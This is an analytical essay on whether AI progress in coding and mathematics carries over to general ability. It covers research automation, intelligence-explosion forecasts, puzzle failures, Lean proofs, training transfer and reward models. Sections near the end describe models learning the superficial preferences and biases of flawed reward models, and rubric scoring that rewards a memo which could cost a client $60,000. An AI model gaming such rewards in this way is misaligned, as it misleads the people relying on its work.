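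None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the human experts' submissions did either, and 72% of the human submissions combined existing methods largely as published. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent something, so the result doesn't establish whether AI can invent new methods or only recombines known ideas, as Patel's critics could argue.

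TasteVal also gives the researcher a problem to solve, so it doesn't test the choice of problem. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with the papers that people in the same areas later published, and found that the proposals fell well short of matching them. The agents were better at finding the general directions that people pursued than at turning them into specific approaches. But a proposal could differ from what people publish because it is better, so the comparison tests whether AI shares researchers' judgement, and only indirectly whether AI's judgement is good.

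### From better methods to general ability

Patel has good precedents for his claim that better methods spread. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at predicting all kinds of text and generating images. Developers first refined reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and people now use them in many fields.

But a method can work in many fields without producing a model that is good at all of them. A transformer trained only on English text can't draw, however good its design, because it also needs pictures. To turn better methods into general ability, automated researchers would have to find good data for every field or invent a way of learning that needs much less data.

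Patel thinks AI could do the work on data too, and cites *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), a study he did with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton. Patel and Han collected public training datasets and public recipes for building models from 2019 to 2025, trained small models with combinations of the two, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The improvements in data reduced the computing power needed for a given score by a factor of 12, while the improvements in model design and training reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

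The datasets improved mainly because researchers got better at filtering text and at generating synthetic data. Patel says that this takes no expertise outside machine learning. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt adds that an automated researcher could test many such improvements by training models on different data and comparing them. If so, data is a large part of the work, as Wu says, but much of it can be checked.

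The study may not apply to the largest models. Patel and Han think careful filtering matters more for small models, which have less room for useless text. They also say better designs were probably valuable mainly because they made much larger training runs possible, a benefit that a comparison of small models can't measure.

A more basic limit is that filtering can't supply what people never wrote down, such as an accountant's knowledge that a particular lift company overcharges. Patel's premise about better methods is therefore most plausible if those methods improve AI's ability to learn. A new accountant could find out about the lift company by asking colleagues and looking at old bills, and an AI that learned as easily could do the same.

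Daniel Kokotajlo, who publishes forecasts with the AI Futures Project, expects automated research to produce AI of this kind. In a conversation in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he predicts that AI's need for so much data will "melt away relatively quickly" once research speeds up. Patel has argued for the past year and a half that current models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. His conclusion depends on automated researchers fixing that weakness. Tests such as learning an unfamiliar video game would help them measure progress, but a game usually shows the player a score, whereas an accountant who approves a false invoice may never find out.

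### How soon it could happen

In the same conversation, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. He thinks companies are slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Erdil's median estimate for full automation is 2040.

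They disagree mainly about whether better software would be enough. In what Erdil calls a "software-only singularity", the supply of computing power and real-world data stays roughly fixed, while each generation of AI finds better ways to use them. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident that these improvements would continue for long.

A simple calculation with made-up numbers shows why they can disagree so much. Suppose researchers take 12 months to double the efficiency of their methods, and each doubling produces AI that does research twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 and 6.75 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else runs out. If each doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though the AI keeps getting faster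 at research.

METR's assessment doesn't settle which case is closer to the truth. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. A year of faster progress also wouldn't show how much harder later improvements will be to find.

Some methods also give most of their benefit only in very large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale but four times as efficient with 100,000 times as much computing power. Past progress in software may therefore have depended partly on the growth in computing power. Davidson thinks this weakens the case for a software-only explosion, but probably only slightly, because companies are likely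 to remeasure their progress every few months, when computing power has grown only a little.

Erdil expects AI to advance beyond coding in the meantime. He predicts that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the large online shop Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. LeCun uses household chores as an example of what robots still can't do, so if Erdil is right, AI could make large gains outside coding without an intelligence explosion.

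## Do explicit rules explain the success? Translation, puzzles and proofs

Language models translate well between widely used languages, but in 2025 leading models failed at a well-known puzzle once it had more than about eight pieces. These results are not what we would expect if explicit rules explained the success of coding agents, because models should then do best at formal proofs and puzzles and worst at translation.

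### Translation

Early translation programs applied explicit rules, which linguists wrote by hand as dictionaries and grammars. These rules were hard to get right. For example, the English verb "know" is usually *savoir* in French when the object is a fact and *connaître* when it is a person or a place. But an actor who knows her lines can say *je sais mon texte*, although a text isn't a fact. A linguist can add an exception for things learned by heart, but then the program has to determine whether "lines" means an actor's lines or lines on a map. A usable system needed thousands of such rules, and they often conflicted.

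Around 1990, researchers at IBM tried using examples instead. Canada's parliament publishes its debates in English and French, so a program could count which French words tended to appear in translations of sentences containing a given English word, and which French words tended to follow each other. Nobody had to write a rule for when to use *savoir*. These systems overtook the hand-written ones as more translated text became available, and neural networks trained on similar examples later overtook both.

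Most languages have too little translated text for this, but more than half have both a dictionary and a grammar book (Aycock, Stap and colleagues, 2024, *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*). A model that could learn to translate from a grammar book would be very useful, and would also be evidence that written rules help. Tanzer and colleagues had built a test of this, called *Machine Translation from One Book*, using Kalamang, a language from western New Guinea that the models hadn't seen in training. They put a 500-page grammar in the model's prompt and asked it to translate short sentences. The results suggested that a model could learn to translate from the book.

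The book also contains over 1,000 example sentences with English translations, so the model might have learned from those and ignored the grammar. To test this, Aycock and colleagues separated the examples from the explanations, which make up about four-fifths of the text, and gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash, a cheap Google model from 2024. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short strings of letters and words a translation shares with a human one.

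| In the prompt | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about Kalamang | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| The whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |
| Only the book's examples | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Only the book's explanations | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples, a word list and 400 more translated sentences | 40.7 | 46.6 |

The model translated into English as well with the examples alone as with the whole book. It did 3.6 points worse with the examples alone when translating into Kalamang, but the gap shrank to 0.7 points when the examples came in a clearer format with word-by-word notes. Aycock and colleagues think the explanations helped mainly by mentioning more Kalamang words. Across all their prompts, the score closely followed the share of the test's vocabulary that appeared in the prompt. That would also explain why the model did better with the explanations alone than with no help.

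The same model's scores for two better-known languages also suggest that examples matter most. Without a book, it scored 65.2 translating into English from Nepali and 41.3 from Guarani, a language of Paraguay. Linguists have described the grammar of both, but there is far more Nepali text online, and Nepali is closely related to Hindi. Adding a grammar book made little difference for Nepali and lowered the Guarani score to 38.7.

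Grammar did help with a different task, picking a real Kalamang sentence over a version with its words in the wrong order. The model did best when it had both the examples and a list of the language's features, such as its usual word order. A stronger model might also get more out of the explanations than Gemini 1.5 Flash did.

Translation has no exact check either, because a sentence can have many good translations. A language model can therefore do well at a task without complete rules or an exact check, so the supply of examples best explains its success at translation. This supports Newport's point about training data better than his point about structured languages. But a mistake in one translated sentence usually doesn't affect the next, so examples might be enough for translation but not for a long job that a single mistake can ruin.

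### The Tower of Hanoi

A puzzle with many moves is a good test of such a job. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave language models four puzzles with simple rules and gradually made each one larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, the Tufts robot's puzzle, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved the puzzle with five disks but almost always failed with about eight or more.

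Shojaee and colleagues then included the solution procedure in the prompt, so the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had trouble following logical steps, and that current methods might be running into fundamental barriers.

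Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a short comment written largely by Claude Opus. One of its objections, that some of the River Crossing puzzles the models failed had no solution, was plainly right. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, subject to rules about who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-seat boat even for dozens of people, but with that boat the puzzle can't be solved for six or more pairs.

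Lawsen also argued that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi but cut their answers short because the full solutions were so long. One stopped partway and wrote that it was doing so "to avoid making this too long". Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens has room to solve the puzzle with at most 12 disks. Lawsen concedes that most models failed with well under 12 disks, and suggests that they misjudged how much room they had.

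Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested both objections in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. They kept each answer short by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, but the model still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress. The length of the answer therefore can't fully explain the failures.

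The River Crossing results were quite different once the puzzles had solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across with a four-seat boat, which took up to 200 moves, but it struggled with five pairs and a three-seat boat. Both versions have the same explicit rules. The difference is probably that a four-seat boat allows a simple routine that works for any number of pairs, while five pairs with a three-seat boat have very few safe moves. This explains the results better than Shojaee and colleagues' suggestion that models did badly at River Crossing because large versions are rare on the web, since a version with 100 pairs must be rarer than one with five.

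### Why long solutions fail

The Tower of Hanoi gets longer very quickly. To move $n$ disks, the player has to move the top $n-1$ out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the others back on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which comes to $2^n - 1$ moves in total. If a model gets each move right with probability $p$ and a single wrong move ruins the solution, it solves the puzzle with probability

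$$p^{\,2^n-1}.$$

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve the 8-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 255 moves, 77% of the time. It would solve the 10-disk version, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36% of the time, and it would practically never solve the 20-disk version. A model can therefore fail at a large puzzle even if it gets nearly every move right.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, and Raju and Netrapalli (2026) report in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that it fits real results badly. They propose that a language model's attention to the text is always slightly inaccurate. The inaccuracies build up over a long task, and the model makes a mistake once they pass a threshold. For a task of length $c$, they derive the accuracy

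$$a(c) = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\;\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\ \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right),$$

where $r$ is the amount of noise, $q$ is roughly the number of ways in which the model might plausibly go wrong, and $\Gamma$ and $\gamma$ are the gamma function and its incomplete version. If $q = 2$, this simplifies to $1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. The table compares the two formulas, with $r$ chosen so that they agree at 8 disks.

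| Disks | Moves | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 31% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 9% |

When errors accumulate, a model goes from almost always succeeding to almost always failing within three disks, even though the amount of noise stays the same. Some researchers treat such an abrupt failure as a sign that a model isn't reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), for example, argue in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that a model that reasons should get worse gradually, while one that matches patterns should collapse. If Raju and Netrapalli are right, a model that follows the correct procedure can collapse too.

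Raju and Netrapalli tested this by telling three models exactly which disk to move at each step. They labelled the disks in random order so that the models couldn't rely on a memorised solution. Accuracy still fell as the number of moves grew, following the curve predicted by the formula. But a formula with two adjustable numbers can fit many declining curves, and this one failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, where it worked only when the prompt required a particular method of adding.

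If small errors are the problem, correcting them should help. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve a puzzle with 20 disks. Each call to the model asked for a single move and gave it only the current position, the previous move and the general strategy. A program discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format. It asked for the same move repeatedly until one answer had come up three more times than any other, then made that move. The system got all 1,048,575 moves right.

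Suppose again that each answer is right with probability $p$, and that an answer needs a lead of $k$ votes. In the worst case, where all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the chance of getting $s$ moves right is

$$\left(1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^{k}\right)^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.999$ and $k = 3$, the system would complete the 20-disk puzzle 99.9% of the time, even though its model is no more accurate on each attempt than the one that solves 10 disks 36% of the time.

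Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake most of the time. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show this in *LEAD* with a puzzle called Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. They gave the model the strategy and asked for one move at a time. With voting, GPT-5.2 at its low reasoning setting solved the puzzle in every run with 14 checkers on each side and in 96% of runs with 16, but in none with 15. The puzzle with 15 takes 255 moves, the same number as the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, but in a few positions the model chose the wrong move more than half the time, so adding votes made that move more likely to win.

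Pushkin and Abbé fixed most of this by asking the model for the next eight moves whenever its votes were split, since a wrong move can cause an obvious problem a few moves later. GPT-5.2 then solved the 15-checker puzzle every time. The difficult positions differed from model to model, so the difficulty seems to come from quirks of each model rather than from the puzzle.

Newer models have not become equally good at all puzzles with explicit rules. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a 2026 paper, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.0 Pro succeed at rearranging stacks of blocks, another of Apple's four puzzles. Utsho and colleagues tested six models on nine puzzles. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, and by a wide margin on logic problems, but it failed at the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi, which Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved. Only two of the six models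 solved even the easiest sudoku. The models had to read and write each sudoku as a string of 81 characters, and any formatting error counted as a failure, so the scores may understate some models' ability at sudoku.

These puzzles count against the simple form of the explicit-rules view. Models had complete rules and sometimes a complete procedure, but still failed on long solutions. A much weaker model could make a million moves once a program used voting to catch its mistakes. This fits the view that coding agents depend on checks, although voting catches random errors and doesn't check whether a move is right.

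### Letting the model write a program

All these experiments made the model write out every move. A coding agent would write something like this instead:

```python
def hanoi(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        hanoi(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print(start, "to", goal)
        hanoi(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
```

The function moves the smaller disks out of the way, moves the largest one, and then moves the smaller ones on top of it. It is just as short for 20 disks as for three. The model has to get five lines right instead of a million moves, and the computer follows them without the noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe. When Lawsen asked four models for a program that solves 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, but the result is not surprising, since this function appears in many programming textbooks.

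Because the function is so common, writing it may show only that the model remembers it. River Crossing is a better example of what programs add. With five pairs and a three-seat boat, each of the ten people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives $2^{11}$, or 2,048, possible arrangements. A program can discard the unsafe ones and search the rest for a route in a fraction of a second, so the model only has to turn the puzzle's rules into code correctly.

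Explicit rules do help here, because a programmer can't write a similar search for the best translation of a poem. But they help by letting the model hand the work to a computer, not by making the model itself good at following rules. So a model's failure to solve the Tower of Hanoi by hand is a poor reason to doubt coding agents, which can run programs. The failure is more relevant to long jobs in which no program can do the steps, such as negotiating a contract over several months.

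### How Lean checks a proof

In Lean, the author of a proof writes the theorem as a precise statement and then gives the steps that prove it. This short proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
theorem even_sum (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ k, a = 2 * k) (hb : ∃ m, b = 2 * m) :
    ∃ n, a + b = 2 * n := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨m, hm⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨k + m, by omega⟩
```

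The assumptions are that $a = 2k$ and $b = 2m$ for some whole numbers $k$ and $m$, and the goal is to find an $n$ with $a + b = 2n$. The two `obtain` lines name $k$ and $m$. The last line uses $k + m$ as $n$, and Lean's built-in procedure `omega` confirms that $2k + 2m = 2(k + m)$. If the author had written $k \times m$ by mistake, Lean would have rejected the line and displayed an error.

Procedures such as `omega` are complicated and could contain bugs, so Lean requires them to produce a complete proof from a few basic rules of logic. A small program called the kernel then checks every step. People therefore don't need to read the proof, but they still need to read the theorem to check that it is the one they meant to prove. If the author had mistyped the goal as $a + b = n$, Lean would have accepted a proof of something trivial.

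Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a model can keep trying with little risk that a wrong answer will eventually pass, as one might with a faulty test suite.

### The mathematics of 2026

Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean community certified the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks. Within a week, a version appeared with 76,000 lines instead of 17 million, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both versions by computer. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach at first, but says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

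In October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, 2026, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

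The other 55% are in the ordinary mixture of words and symbols that mathematicians use, so the model's ability is not limited to Lean's formal language. Mathematics written this way still depends on strict logic, but it leaves out many small steps, and somebody has to read it to find the mistakes. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that he had counted 12 or 13 new papers in two months about the Hodge conjecture, another famous open problem. All but one were nonsense, probably written by language models, and he needed several minutes with each to be sure.

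Litt gave the interview before the major results of 2026, and he was more cautious than the people who produced those results would be now. He said models had not solved problems requiring creativity, and that the open problems they had solved were about as hard as the easier questions in an international contest for school students. He found models good at inequalities and optimisation but poor at algebraic geometry and number theory, where they mostly looked for something similar in the literature and added a step or two.

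The Riemann hypothesis belongs to number theory, so that weakness didn't last. But explicit rules still can't explain why Litt found models better at some fields of mathematics than others, because every field has the same rules of logic. Litt's explanations were that examples were easier to generate in the fields where models did better, and that a model could often explore problems in them by writing code.

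Litt also thought the main obstacle in mathematics, as everywhere else, was that models couldn't do work that takes a person six months. He said he wouldn't be surprised if they began doing good mathematical research once they could handle software projects of that length. This held up well. In 2026 agents ported Bun, a job that Sumner thought would have taken three engineers a year, and models solved major open problems within months of that.

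One of those problems concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents showed in 88 hours that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. If all the agents worked the whole time, they did about 100 years of work in total. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute leaves it unclear how much of the idea came from the agents.

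### Proving theorems and asking questions

People had already posed all these problems. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord argues that choosing what to prove is often more important than proving it. Computers took over arithmetic in the twentieth century and have since taken over much of algebra, and he expects them to take over proof too. He ranks asking good questions and inventing new fields above proof.

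A machine can't find good questions by trying them all. Ord points out that there are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than there are particles in the observable universe. The unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, is very short, and an OpenAI model settled a famous conjecture about it in May 2026. But a machine that went through statements one by one would not reach that problem before the stars burned out, even if it could prove any true statement in a microsecond. Mathematicians somehow find the important questions while considering very few others.

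Ord also argues that a question can contain most of the information in its answer. A theorem that answers a yes-or-no question adds one bit, the yes or the no, to what the question already contained. This neatly shows that questions matter, but it doesn't measure how hard the answer is to find. Bernhard Riemann stated his hypothesis in 1859, and mathematicians have spent 167 years trying to determine that one bit.

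New fields are a stronger example. For two thousand years after Euclid, nobody developed the geometry of curved spaces or of more than three dimensions. Ord thinks someone could have explained the main ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand. Solving problems faster within Euclid's geometry would not necessarily have led to these ideas.

Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without these abilities. That is a good answer to anyone who thought a model needed them to prove a major theorem, but not to Ord, who accepts that AI may automate proof completely and asks what would be left. Patel agrees that inventing a field such as group theory matters far more than settling a question about points in a plane.

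Still, proving a theorem and asking questions overlap more than Ord's list suggests. Anyone proving something like the Riemann hypothesis has to decide which smaller results would help, and many of those are new questions. Claude must have chosen a great many of them well, even if Alpöge supplied the overall approach. Similarly, Litt suspects that a new technique may be a hundred familiar ideas put together, and that much of what it takes to combine them is time.

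The difference is that a smaller result is meant to help prove a theorem. If it does, it was worth asking for, and Lean can confirm that the theorem follows. A new field has no such theorem by which to judge its questions. Ord notes that nobody has a good benchmark for mathematical questions, so there is no automatic reward for training a model to ask them. The nearest substitute is whether other mathematicians take up a question and find it fruitful, which can take decades. Ord thinks models might acquire the skill anyway, possibly quickly, from reading mathematics or learning to prove things. He wrote this in August 2026, and the proofs that followed that autumn answered questions that people had already asked.

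## Can training reach work that has no automatic check?

Coding agents learn much of their skill by practising on tasks that a program can mark. No program can mark most legal advice, teaching or management. Practice on mathematics and code might still make a model better at that work. Where it doesn't, developers can try a less exact check, such as a second model that imitates human judgement.

### What carries over from mathematics and code

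*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much skill carries over by training three copies of a small model with reinforcement learning. One copy practised on mathematics problems, another on programming problems, and the third on questions from other subjects. Each copy had 40,000 problems, all with answers that a program could check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on nine of the paper's 16 tests.

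| Test | Before | After mathematics | After code | After other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| Harder programs (BigCodeBench) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
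| Finance (FinBench) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |
| Medical research (PubMedQA) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |

Practice on mathematics raised the scores on six of the seven programming tests. Practice on code did little for mathematics and even lowered the score on one set of short programs. Neither helped with law or finance, and the medical results were mixed.

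Hu and colleagues conclude that skill carries over between tasks with similar patterns of reasoning. As evidence, they had Claude solve tasks from each field and labelled its steps as planning, calculating, checking and so on. The mix of steps in mathematics was closer to the mix in programming than to the mix in law, finance and medicine.

Another possible explanation is that the model, which has only 1.5 billion weights, lacked the necessary facts. The last column of the table shows that practice on questions from other subjects didn't help with law or finance either, although the model got much better at its training questions. It began at 26.1% on the medical exams, about the score expected from guessing among four options. Reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already does occasionally, so it can't supply many missing facts.

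Hu and colleagues also compared 18 published models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the fields they were trained on and fell by 3.19 points in other fields. Results varied by model, however. Eight of the 18 got worse in the fields they were trained on, and six got better in other fields.

Some of the changes are also too large to be changes in ability. One model trained on code and mathematics fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on a test of whether statements about a table are true or false. Guessing would score about 50%, so the model must often have failed to give an answer that the marking program could read.

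The same problem can make transfer look larger than it is. When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training on a different model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, its score on the medical exams rose from 20.1% to 53.5%. Since mathematics problems don't teach medicine, the model presumably knew many of the answers already, and the training made it better at working towards an answer and stating it in the expected form.

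### Bringing out what a model already knows

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found far more transfer than Hu and colleagues did. They trained a Qwen model with 4 billion weights on 5,000 prompts at a time and varied the prompts and the reward separately. The prompts were competition mathematics, questions from many subjects, or ordinary chat requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. The reward came either from comparing the final answer with a known one or from a reward model, which scores the whole response. The chat requests have no known answers, so only the reward model could score them.

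| Training prompts | Reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics | Known answer | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Many subjects | Known answer | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

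The conversation score is the length-adjusted percentage of requests on which a language model judge preferred the model's answer to one by GPT-4 Turbo. Training on mathematics problems raised this score from 4.3 to 29.9 and the programming score from 58.5 to 82.9. Training on chat prompts raised the programming score almost as much and the conversation score far more. It also improved mathematics about as much as training on mathematics problems did, although only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics.

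The two studies' results probably differ mainly because they started from different kinds of model. Yin and colleagues' Qwen model had learned to predict text but hadn't been trained as an assistant. The model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had already learned to imitate the reasoning of a much stronger model, so it had already made the easiest improvements. Yin and colleagues also tried Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. Mathematics practice raised its programming score only from 54.9 to 56.7 and its conversation score from 20.8 to 23.3.

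A smaller experiment supports this explanation. Training on just 1,000 chat prompts raised the Qwen model's programming score to 83.5. So few prompts can't teach much programming, even if some are about computers. The model must have learned most of the skill from its earlier training text, and the chat training got it to use that skill.

Yin and colleagues examined the model's wrong answers on MATH500 and found that hardly any were correct solutions in the wrong format. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6% after mathematics practice, so the improvement involves more than learning to write an answer in the right place. Yin and colleagues don't report a similar breakdown for programming.

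Whether training improves other skills also depends on the method. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained two copies of a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on the same mathematics problems. One copy practised by reinforcement learning, and the other imitated a stronger model's worked solutions. Both became much better at mathematics. But on a programming test, the copy that practised rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the one that imitated fell to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, the model scored 69.2% before training, 70.0% after practice and 42.3% after imitation.

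In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts, so training strengthens text it was already fairly likely to write. Imitation trains it to write like another model, including habits of wording unrelated to mathematics. Huan and colleagues saw this in the tokens whose probabilities changed most. After reinforcement learning, these were mostly words that connect steps of an argument, such as "but" and "so", while after imitation they included many words irrelevant to the task.

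All these models are tiny compared with the leading ones. Experiments on small models can show that a kind of transfer is possible, for example that training on chat requests improves mathematics. They are much less useful for finding the limits of transfer, because a small model has less knowledge for training to bring out. A large model trained on thousands of court judgments might improve more at legal work after practice on mathematics than a small one would.

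Hu and colleagues found no sign that larger models transfer skill better, but they compared only a few pairs of models, none larger than 32 billion weights, and in one pair the larger model came from a different family. The tests are also short questions. Yin and colleagues did not study long tasks in which an agent uses tools, so their results give little evidence about whether an agent that can stay organised through a week of programming could do the same through a week of legal work.

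### Training a second model to judge

When skill doesn't carry over, developers need a reward for the work itself. A common substitute for an automatic check is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. In the usual method, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

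$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

If A's score is 1 higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is 3 higher, the chance is 95%. After this training, the reward model can score millions of new answers without a person to judge them or a known answer to compare them with.

In Yin and colleagues' experiments, this made a large difference to conversation. When the reward came from checking responses against known answers, the conversation score never rose above 35.1. A model trained elsewhere with the same kind of reward, on 46 times as many questions from many subjects, reached only 30.3. A reward that checks only the final answer gives the model no reason to make the rest of its response clear or considerate.

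The comparison may favor reward models, because the judge was another language model and could prefer the same kinds of answers. Yin and colleagues therefore repeated it with a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Chat training still beat mathematics practice, but the chat-trained model's score fell from 61.2 to 21.9, and the mathematics-trained model's fell from 29.9 to 8.9. The chat-trained model also wrote longer answers, but these don't explain the whole difference, because on another conversation test it still led by 77.0 to 62.8 after an adjustment for length and formatting.

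Gunjal, Wang and colleagues point out in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) that reward models tend to pick up superficial preferences, such as for long answers or tidy formatting, and the biases of the people whose comparisons they were trained on. A model trained against such a reward model will learn to satisfy these preferences and biases too.

Faulty scores can also ruin training. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026) built reward models for coding agents from records of agents' sessions, labelled by whether the tests had passed. Two early versions were almost equally good at choosing the best of several attempts, raising the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But when the team used them as rewards in training, one produced steady improvement and the other made the training collapse.

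The two versions differed in how closely their scores matched actual success rates. If a reward model gives a group of attempts scores of about 0.9, about 90% of them should be correct. The average gap between score and success rate was about 8 percentage points in the version that worked and 21 in the version that failed. Choosing the best attempt requires only the top score to be right, but reinforcement learning uses every score, so it also learns from failed attempts that the reward model rates too highly.

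When Shum and colleagues trained a model with both tests and their final reward model, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose three points more than with tests alone. The reward model also raised the score of Qwen3-Coder-Max, one of Qwen's stronger coding models, from 67.0% to 74.6% by choosing among its attempts. But they used test results both to train their reward models and to find out which one was unreliable. Developers who want to train a model to give legal advice have no comparable record of which advice was right.

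### Rubrics and a legal memo

A rubric divides a judgement into smaller ones. For each task, somebody lists what a good answer should contain and gives each item a weight. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether the answer meets each item. Gunjal and colleagues calculate the reward as

$$r = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j c_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the weight of item $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. With a single item that a program can check, this is the same as ordinary RLVR.

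Suppose a client wants to break a software contract and asks whether a court would enforce the $60,000 penalty it sets. Two attempts at a memo might score as follows, using the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to items of different importance.

| Item | Weight | Memo A | Memo B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the legal test for an excessive penalty | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Compares the $60,000 with the supplier's likely loss | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
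| Avoids claiming more certainty than the law allows | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Cites a relevant court decision | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Recommends a next step | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |

The weights add up to 4.3, so Memo A scores 3.6/4.3, or about 0.84, and Memo B scores 1. But clause 14 of the contract lets the client leave for free by giving notice before Friday. Memo A mentions this and recommends sending the notice today. Memo B doesn't mention the clause and recommends negotiating with the supplier, which could cost the client $60,000. Training on these two attempts would make memos like B more likely.

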